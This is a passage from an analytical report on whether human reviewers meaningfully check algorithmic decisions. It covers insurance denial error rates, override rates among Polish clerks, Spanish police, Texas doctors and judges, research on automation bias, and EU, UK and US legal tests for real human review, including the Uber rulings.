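KFF reports that 11.5% of denials were appealed in 2024 and that 80.7% of those appealed were reversed, so 9.3% of all denials were reversed. Another 88.5% were never appealed. The share of denials that were wrong is therefore between 9%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, and 98%, if all of them were.

The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the appeal rate. Raising the insurers' reversal rate from 0% to 100% would move the range up by only 11.5 points, from 0%–88.5% to 11.5%–100%. With the families' figures in the *Lokken* lawsuit, a 0.2% appeal rate and a 90% reversal rate, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

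The assumptions about the reviewers are doubtful, so we now drop them. If a share *f* of the reversals undid correct denials, and a share *m* of the upheld denials were wrong, then *a* × [*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*m*] replaces *a* × *r* at both ends of the range.

| Assumption, applied to the 2024 figures | Possible error rate among all denials |
|---|---|
| All reversals correct, all upheld denials sound | 9% to 98% |
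| Half the reversals undid correct denials | 5% to 93% |
| Half the upheld denials were wrong | 10% to 99% |
| Nothing assumed about the reviewers | 0% to 100% |
| All reversals correct, all upheld denials sound, and denials that people appealed were wrong at least as often as the rest | 9% to 81% |

The last row adds the assumption that people who didn't appeal had weaker cases on average than people who did. Their error rate then can't exceed the reversal rate of 80.7%, and neither can the overall error rate. The assumption is plausible, but it could fail in the cases that matter most. Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline may be especially badly placed to appeal, and some of them have the strongest need for care.

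Even with this assumption, the range covers 72 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from denials that nobody appealed, so narrowing the range much would require reviewing those files, not just collecting better data on appeals.

### What 247 files revealed

The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for denials from the first week of June 2019. It drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials, whether or not they had been appealed, from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered nearly 80% of members. Three were ineligible. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked the other 247, and physicians read the medical records when the answer depended on clinical judgement.

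The reviewers found that 33 of the 247 requests had met Medicare's rules, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). After weighting for how it drew the sample, the Inspector General estimated that 13.3% of denials were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%.

The study should be compared with appeals from 2019, not from 2022, when it came out and insurers reversed 83% of appealed denials. In 2019, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers reversed 81.6% of those, according to KFF. Those figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 6% to 99%. The study's sample of 247 files narrowed that 93-point range to about 10 points.

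One of the 33 was a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who needed a walker. The insurer refused the walker because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, but the Medicare rules contain no such limit. The physicians concluded that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane.

Across the 15 insurers, the sample implies about 1,631 wrong denials in that week. The insurers reversed only about 343 of them, roughly one in five, within three months. In the sample, they had reversed every wrong denial that somebody appealed. On this evidence, internal appeals worked well for the wrongly refused patients who used them, but most wrongly refused patients did not appeal. If patients at these insurers appealed 7.5% of denials, the rate across the programme, then about 11% of the unappealed denials were wrong.

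The same figures suggest that many reversals did not correct errors. Across the programme, insurers reversed on appeal about 6.1% of all denials (7.5% × 81.6%). In the Inspector General's sample, only 2.8% of denials were both wrong and later reversed. If both figures are accurate, more than half of the reversals undid denials that the experts would have let stand. Insurers may have reversed these because of new evidence or because they chose not to contest the appeal. This estimate is rough because the 2.8% could be as high as 5.7%, and the sample may have missed reversals that took longer than three months.

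The 13% figure depends on what counts as wrong. Insurers could use their own clinical criteria as long as these were no more restrictive than Medicare's, and the government's guidance was so vague that the Inspector General couldn't tell whether some of the 33 denials had been allowed. But the review procedure gave insurers an advantage. One physician could find that care was unnecessary, while three had to agree that it was necessary. The reviewers also saw only the records that the insurers sent them.

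AHIP called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. If they denied the other 5%, and 13% of those denials were wrong, they wrongly denied about 0.7% of all requests. That is a fair measure of how rarely insurers wrongly deny a request, but it doesn't contradict the 13%, which covers only the requests they denied.

Sampling can also expose faults that an organisation hasn't noticed. The Inspector General separately sampled refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18% were wrong. In one case, an insurer's software picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered this only when the Inspector General asked for the file, and said the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

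The study doesn't estimate separate error rates for denials that software made or recommended. It is also old, so the error rate today could be higher or lower than 13%. Insurers denied 5.7% of prior authorisation requests in 2019 and 7.7% in 2024, and since 2024 a federal rule has limited their use of criteria stricter than Medicare's.

### Why Michigan was so different

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that MiDAS had a "92% error rate", because judges had affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings people appealed. It was wrong to treat the reversal rate on appeal as the error rate for all findings, but the figure wasn't far off, since review also overturned 70% of the unappealed findings. The same method would have given Medicare Advantage an error rate of 82% in 2019, about six times the Inspector General's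 estimate.

The most likely explanation is that appellants in the two systems differed in how well they could tell a bad decision from a good one. A doctor's office that deals with insurers every day can often tell which denials are worth appealing, so wrong denials are more likely to be appealed. In Michigan, the software treated anyone's unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and many people didn't see the notice in time. Whether they appealed depended much less on whether they had cheated, so the unappealed findings were wrong nearly as often as the appealed ones.

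The two reviews also used different standards. Michigan's agency re-examined its own findings and reversed those it couldn't justify, even when the person had been overpaid, while the Inspector General's experts checked whether a request had met the coverage rules. This difference may explain some of the gap between 70% and 11%, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

### Are low reversal rates more reassuring?

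Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care, compared with 95% for skilled nursing. The rate may be lower because insurers decide requests for long-term acute care more carefully, or because their appeal reviewers are upholding wrong denials.

Even if every appeal decision was correct, the bounds don't show whether denials for long-term acute care or for skilled nursing were wrong more often. Patients appealed 36% of the long-term acute care denials, and between 13% and 77% of all those denials could have been wrong. For skilled nursing, where they appealed 18%, the range is 17% to 99%.

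The comparison changes again when wrong denials are counted as a share of all requests. Insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term acute care and 12% of those for skilled nursing, according to KFF. Multiplying these denial rates by the error rates above gives between 8 and 50 wrong denials per 100 requests for long-term acute care, and between 2 and 12 per 100 for skilled nursing. A patient who requests long-term acute care may well be more likely to be wrongly denied, even though that service has the much lower reversal rate.

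## Why do some human reviewers almost never overrule the algorithm?

Most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, so the only human likely to catch the mistake is the first-line reviewer. Some reviewers change almost nothing. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than 1 in 100 results, while doctors in a Medicare pilot in Texas approved more than half of the requests that hadn't passed the first stage. The low rates seem to come largely from working conditions, such as reviewers having very little time for each case or having to give reasons only when they disagree. But a reviewer may also agree because the algorithm is usually right.

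### Under 1% in Poland and 5% in Spain

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software scored each person on 24 questions. Eight of the answers came from the job centre's records, and a clerk entered the rest during an interview. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job schemes. They had no right to appeal the result, so the clerk was the main safeguard.

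Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*). About half the clerks never changed one. These figures come from the tool's first half-year, and Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska think changes probably became more common later (*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd*, 2021).

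The 0.58% also leaves out much of the clerks' effect on the result, which they could influence through the answers they entered. Homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers to the question of why a person found it hard to take up work. For a homeless person, one clerk ticked "too much competition" if the problem was the missing address, and poor self-presentation if it was hygiene. Some clerks made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), again found staff working around the tool without openly correcting it.

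Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. In the version used from 2019, an officer filled in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software calculated one of five risk levels, which determined how much protection the woman got. Officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. That figure is from 2014, when police used an earlier version of the form.

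Eticas reports that officers could raise the level but not lower it, as do Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. The 95% therefore includes officers who thought the level was too high but could not lower it. Officers could have raised the level in most cases, since 87% of active cases in 2021 were at the two lowest levels.

VioGén-2 replaced the system in October 2024, and a new police protocol for using it took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The trade union CCOO explains that the protocol abolishes the lowest risk level, "unappreciated". Raising a woman's risk level from "unappreciated" to "low" used to count as an override and no longer can, so a new override figure would not be directly comparable with the old one.

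### Texas doctors and American judges

WISeR, the pilot that brought AI-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare in January 2026, seems to have a far higher override rate. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and doctors' reviews raised the total to 84%, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Doctors therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first, or 58%.

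But these doctors may have been making the first decision, not overruling one. Cohere Health, which handles the Texas requests, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Humata Health, its counterpart in Oklahoma, says its software can approve a request at once but must send everything else to a clinician. If the Texas software works the same way, it left those 38 cases for the doctors to decide.

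Some of the 22 may also have succeeded because of new evidence. Medical practices in the pilot complained about requests for additional documents, according to RISE Health's *New report*. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cautions that the figures cover a short period in one state.

In Washington state, another contractor, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved in the pilot's first three months, according to government records that EFF (2026), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. According to the same records, the companies earn money from each request they deny unless an appeal reverses the denial, and poor quality scores reduce their payments by only 5% to 10%. So the Texas rate doesn't represent the whole pilot, and requiring a clinician to approve every denial doesn't guarantee a high approval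 rate.

Judges provide better evidence that people will depart from a score. The Public Safety Assessment, used in parts of the United States, estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, judges departed from its recommendation about 30% of the time, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. That figure does not show whether the departures improved outcomes.

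| Reviewers | Outputs changed | What the figure doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job-centre clerks, 2014 | 0.58% | Results that clerks steered through the answers they entered |
| Spanish police using an early version of VioGén | About 5% | Levels that officers thought too high and couldn't lower |
| US judges in the field trial | About 30% | How often judges would have agreed with the score without seeing it |
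| Texas doctors in WISeR, 2026 | 58% of requests not approved at first | Whether the software had recommended refusal |

The score did not necessarily influence the 70% of decisions in which judges agreed with it, because a judge who has never seen the score will often reach the same conclusion from the same criminal record. To account for this, the trial also included cases in which judges didn't get the score. The rate of wrong decisions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

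### How much can anyone check in 20 seconds?

A reviewer changes a result if she thinks it is wrong and then acts on that belief. So

override rate = share of results she thinks are wrong × share of those that she changes

In a 2019 survey of staff at 190 Polish job centres, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked what people did when a profile seemed wrong to them. In response, 58% said they always or mostly changed it, while 33% said they never changed it or mostly left it alone. In 2014, clerks overrode 0.58% of results. If they changed 60% of the results they thought were wrong, they thought about 1% of all results were wrong. If they changed 10%, they thought about 6% were wrong. The override rate alone can't show whether clerks failed to notice mistakes or noticed them and didn't correct them.

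The clerks had little time to notice a wrong result. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Clerks sometimes skipped a question because they believed they knew the answer, which left them poorly placed to notice a result based on a wrong guess.

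The shortest reported review time comes from the US health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system checked whether Cigna accepted the claimed test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents described in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). That is about 100 hours of work in total. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

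Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx only checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures, does not use AI, and never denies care because it runs after treatment. Some of this is fair, since a doctor adds little to a check of whether two codes match, and a refused payment is less serious than a refused operation. But the patient may still have to pay the bill, and nobody can find out in 1.2 seconds whether her circumstances justified an exception.

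It is harder to show that lack of time causes agreement. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied on VioGén's scores more when the pandemic increased their workload, but much else changed during the pandemic. Critics of WISeR similarly say that a human signature is weak protection because busy clinicians tend to defer to the software, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

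An experiment with pathologists gives this argument only partial support. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then showed them an AI's estimate and let them revise their own. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases a specialist abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. This tendency to follow a machine's output despite better evidence against it is called automation bias. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it did seem to make them worse, because the specialists moved further towards the AI's wrong answer.

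Reviewers with little time also have to choose what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it frustrating and ineffective. Others preferred to check borderline marks or the kinds of answer they expected the AI to mark wrongly. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, though the AI's errors were probably elsewhere. The researchers did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

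### Is it the machine, or just seeing an answer first?

Reviewers usually see the algorithm's answer before forming their own. Psychologists call the pull of a first number or suggestion anchoring, and it also happens without computers. In 1975, Ebbesen and Konecni found that judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount.

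The bail study alone doesn't prove much, because the prosecutor may have weighed the same factors sensibly. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports an experiment that removed that possibility. German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled dice to determine how many months the prosecutor would demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Those who rolled three gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled nine gave 7.8, even though both groups knew the demand came from the dice.

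Learning about an earlier decision can even lead experts to reverse their own judgement. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners who had each declared a pair of prints a match years before. They showed each examiner their own pair again, but said it was the pair that the FBI had famously and wrongly matched in a terrorism case. Only one examiner still called it a match. Three said the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide. The sample is tiny, but the examiners were experienced and doing their normal work.

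If reviewers tend to keep the first answer they see, whoever gives it, they should follow a human adviser as readily as an algorithm. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision after seeing a prediction, which some were told came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

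The civil servants may have been warier of algorithms than usual, because they took part soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. But the two earlier experiments gave the same result. So if a junior employee drafted an insurer's refusals instead of software, the doctor who signs them might agree just as often. Internal appeals may have the same problem, since the second reviewer usually knows what the first one decided.

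One remedy is to make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the algorithm's. In a lab study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants who received algorithmic advice about defendants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. That protects them against bad advice but also leads them to ignore good advice. Answering first also takes time that clerks with five-minute interviews don't have.

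### Can reviewers tell when the algorithm is wrong?

Experiments suggest that reviewers are bad at telling whether the algorithm is right, so they may do harm by agreeing with it when it is wrong.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Some saw only a description of the defendant, while others also saw an algorithm's risk estimate. Those who saw the estimate made better predictions than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Participants were poor judges of both the algorithm's accuracy and their own.

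The participants were not judges, and their answers did not send anyone to jail. In a larger study for the European Commission, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions comparable to those they make at work. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

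The reviewers came close to rubber-stamping bias, because they were as likely to accept unfair recommendations as fair ones. This doesn't show that they were careless, since someone who sees a few candidates at a time may find every recommendation reasonable even if the tool favours men over hundreds of cases.

Judges seem less deferential than the people in these experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the existing research that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score fell over time. But nearly all of this research comes from American criminal courts, and judges have advantages that a busy clerk mostly lacks. They hear arguments from both sides, see things that the score leaves out, such as whether a defendant shows remorse, and are used to disagreeing with people.

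### Only disagreement leaves a trace

Reviewers may leave a mistake they notice if correcting it is risky. Polish clerks had to type a justification to change a profile, but not to accept it. The ministry could check the justification, and the software displayed a warning that the system recorded all changes.

Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change, according to *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. Suppose a clerk moves a man out of the third profile and he then drops out of an expensive training course. Her name and reasons are in the file, whereas if she had left him in the third profile and he never worked again, the file would show a result from the ministry's own software.

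This helps to explain why clerks accepted results from a tool they did not think much of. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Trust in the algorithm, the usual explanation for automation bias, can hardly be why people with these views accepted 99.4% of its results.

Managers seem to have made a difference, too. Every job centre used the same software with the same warning, but in 32% of them nobody changed any profiles in the first half-year. At the average caseload, an office with four counsellors would have had more than 900 people to profile and would typically have changed about five profiles, so it is unlikely to have changed none by chance. Niklas reports that some offices treated the computer's decision as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment.

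Like Poland's system, the consultants' plan for Michigan's MiDAS would have made disagreeing with the algorithm harder than agreeing with it. At naviHealth, staff allegedly risked discipline for departing from the algorithm's projections.

The evidence on blame comes from interviews, surveys and comparisons between offices, so it can't show how much each pressure contributed. A job centre could have tested the effect of the written justification by requiring a randomly chosen half of its clerks to write one whether they agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. If the requirement discouraged disagreement mainly because it meant extra work, those clerks would have changed more profiles than the others. They might also have learned to paste in the same sentence every time, so that their agreement looked considered even when it wasn't.

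### Not enough information, not enough power

Faas and colleagues draw on a theory that lists four things an overseer needs: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can weaken, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Speed and blame mostly affect the last two. A rested, motivated reviewer can still fail if she lacks the knowledge or the means to intervene.

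Reviewers often don't know how their past decisions turned out. In a well-known lab study, people with no legal training predicted reoffending fairly well, but they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. People in studies without immediate feedback did much worse, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Real reviewers rarely get such feedback. When a Polish clerk left someone in the third profile, that person usually got no training, so the clerk never saw whether training would have helped. She could accept wrong results for years without seeing any evidence that they were wrong.

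Reviewers also need something to compare the output with. Judges can compare the score with what they hear in court. A doctor who sees only the software's summary can check whether the recommendation follows from it, but not whether the summary is true. In the invented case of Dana Reyes, the insurer's doctor could not have known that the husband listed in the file had died.

Spanish officers are the clearest example of reviewers who lack the power to overrule, since VioGén did not let them lower a risk level. The rule exists because an officer who wrongly lowers a level may leave a woman without protection from a man who then kills her, while wrongly raising one mainly uses up police time. But police time is limited, so protecting a woman whose level is too high can mean less protection for someone else. Because the rule stops officers from correcting levels that are too high, the override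 rate makes them look more satisfied with the software than they may have been.

Reviewers may also be allowed to overrule the algorithm but have little power to change what happens to the person. The Polish clerks could move someone from the third profile to the second, but this only allowed the person to apply for underfunded schemes. Job centres also received extra funds for placing people in work, which encouraged staff to give the available places to the most employable applicants. A clerk might reasonably have concluded that changing the profile of a man with poor prospects would mean typing a justification and attracting the ministry's attention without getting him a place.

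### When agreeing is the right thing to do

A low override rate isn't necessarily a failure. Suppose that software gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, that a reviewer working alone would get 80 right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The two will disagree in about 23 cases, and the software will be right in 19 of them and the reviewer in four. If she overrides the software whenever she disagrees, she will correct four mistakes and make 19 new ones.

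A reviewer would do better to override only when she has relevant information that the software didn't have, such as a fact missing from its data. If that happens in two cases out of 100, she should override 2% of decisions. If it never happens, she should always agree, but then there is no point in paying her to review the decisions. So a more accurate algorithm justifies agreement but doesn't make the review more useful.

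Whether real algorithms are that much better than people depends on the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained one on bail cases and compared it with the judges' decisions. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct, mainly failing to appear in court, nearly as often as defendants with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut this misconduct by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. These reductions are estimates, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

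The Public Safety Assessment, which courts actually use, did less well. Using data from the field trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) estimated that its recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions judges made without it. It recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. Judges, who departed from it in 30% of cases, therefore had better reason to do so than they would have had with Kleinberg's algorithm.

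The Polish algorithm wasn't good enough to justify the clerks' deference to it. After a digital rights group won access to the scoring rules in court, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined how the ministry had built the tool. They found unreliable data about the unemployed, a misapplied statistical model and a formula that the ministry had fitted to its prior assumptions instead of to the results of its analysis. The clerks' own judgement may have been no better, especially after a five-minute interview. But some of the profiles they accepted must have been wrong, and since they accepted 99.4% of the tool's results, they most likely weren't really checking them.

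## What does the law count as a real human review?

EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. A company could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software decides, so regulators and courts require the employee's involvement to be "meaningful". In April 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not shown such involvement when it closed three drivers' accounts. The main European and American laws define a real review by the reviewer's powers and qualifications, and rarely require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

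### Article 22 and the word "solely"

According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when four conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based on automated processing of data, it is based solely on that processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about a state pension has legal effects, and a bank's refusal of a loan has similarly significant ones.

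An organisation may make such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented, it is necessary for a contract with her, or a law authorises it. When the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee clicks "confirm". If her click counts as human involvement, the decision was not solely automated. The bank then needs none of the exceptions in Article 22, and the applicant has no right under that article to have a human look again. He may also lose the right to learn how the software works, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in the Uber case that this right covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally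 makes. He adds that in 2020 Austria's regulator granted a request for this information although the decision was not fully automated.

Much automated decision-making supports human judgement and so seems to fall outside Article 22, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an older article posted online that year. The article says the rule's predecessor was effectively unused and predicts that Article 22 will also see little use.

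The EU's highest court has since made the rule harder to avoid, in a case about the German credit-scoring agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scored an applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The court held that the score can be an automated decision if the lender's refusal rests decisively on it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the ruling to mean that this can be true even when the bank employee has full power to decide otherwise. On that reading, a court has to ask how much the score determined the result, as well as whether the employee had the authority to depart from it. The score's influence is hard to establish from the bank's records alone, because the employee might have refused the same applicant anyway.

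### What Uber couldn't show

Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team had then made the final decision, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Under the company's internal protocols, these employees had to examine facts beyond the software's alert before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted Uber's description of the same process as a thorough investigation by specialists, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*.

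On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. Uber also hadn't made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków risk team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer.

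The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

The court was deciding whether a human had taken part, not whether the drivers had committed fraud or how often Uber's staff got such cases right. An interview is good evidence that a human took part, but weak evidence that the review could have changed anything, because an interviewer can listen and then confirm what the software found. Figures on how many flagged drivers the risk team had cleared would have been more informative, because they would have shown how often staff disagreed with the software, though not whether they were right to disagree.

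Uber maintained that its process included meaningful human review, and stressed that the rulings concerned a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

### From €4,000 a day to €825 million

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had counted in the decisions and roughly how much. Uber responded with more detail about its human review, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated and that revealing more would endanger its security and trade secrets.

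In October 2023 the District Court ruled that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) also records. The judge refused to cap them and said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. Uber was still citing a human review that the higher court had already found inadequate as a reason for not explaining its software.

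The Dutch regulator's much larger fine against Uber, which the company is appealing, concerns decisions with no human reviewer. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the EDPB. The French regulator, CNIL, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's system blocked drivers temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber responded that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters).

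These positions are easier to reconcile if a driver's suspension consists of several decisions. Software may block the account on Monday, and an employee may decide on Friday whether to close it permanently. The employee's review doesn't make Monday's block a human decision, and by then the driver has already lost four days' income.

Drivers are now trying to extend Article 22 beyond suspensions. The foundation WIE International has brought a collective claim that Uber also breaks the rule when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. The dispute partly depends on whether these decisions affect drivers significantly. In 2021 the District Court thought ride allocation had no significant effect, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal found that automated pricing did, because it affects every trip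 and so determines what a driver can earn.

### Authority, competence, the file, time and thought

The European guidance on Article 22 does not count symbolic involvement as human review. Metikoš summarises it as requiring a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. BDK Advokati adds that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data.

The ICO, the British regulator, applies similar tests in its general guidance on AI, which predates Britain's 2025 reform. Reviewers must actively influence the decision, weigh the software's recommendation against the other information and be able to reject that recommendation. If they routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

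In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS adds practical conditions, though not as a legal interpretation. Reviewers need enough time, which depends on the task. Someone can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Reviewers also need training that includes examples of the system's mistakes, and an employer who won't punish them for overriding the system.

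Organisations can satisfy some of these tests on paper without giving reviewers any real influence. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had relevant expertise but no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A reviewer's competence is harder to define when the software is supposed to be better than people. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) argues that meaningful human input is very difficult in such systems, so the law should always treat them as solely automated. That goes too far if the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, such as that a patient's file is out of date.

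The hardest thing to verify is whether the reviewer considered the case. Employees working on Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, could in theory override its notices and understood them well enough to do so, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. A regulator who checked only the employees' job descriptions and access rights would have found nothing wrong.

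The EDPS avoids this problem by defining oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. An experienced reviewer with plenty of time would fail this test if they improved nothing. The test is stricter than the one in the Uber case, and closer to what the affected person cares about. But a careful reviewer who saw only correct decisions would also fail it.

### Which laws require evidence that review works?

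The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept Britain's legal distinction between automated and human decisions but loosened the rules on automated ones. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), organisations may now make most solely automated decisions by default, as long as they inform the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase ministers can define through regulations.

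A British company therefore gains less than an EU company from falsely claiming that a human reviews its decisions. If it admits that its software decides alone, it can usually continue as long as it provides the safeguards. An EU company that admits the same must also fit one of the exceptions in Article 22. In both places, a company that successfully claims meaningful human involvement avoids the duties altogether.

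California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making are similar, but they define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If she meets all three requirements, the rules on automated decisions don't apply.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override them. Organisations that use them must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk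 uses.

A company that meets the AI Act's requirements may still be subject to Article 22. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a decision can still count as automated under the *SCHUFA* test even if a trained overseer with the power to intervene was present.

Several US states instead regulate who may refuse medical care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgement. An insurer that uses a sham reviewer breaches these laws, whereas it might have avoided Article 22 by using one.

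| Law | What it requires of the reviewer | Position in December 2026 | Evidence that reviewers catch mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, according to guidance | In force since 2018 | Not required, though a company may have to show in court what its staff did |
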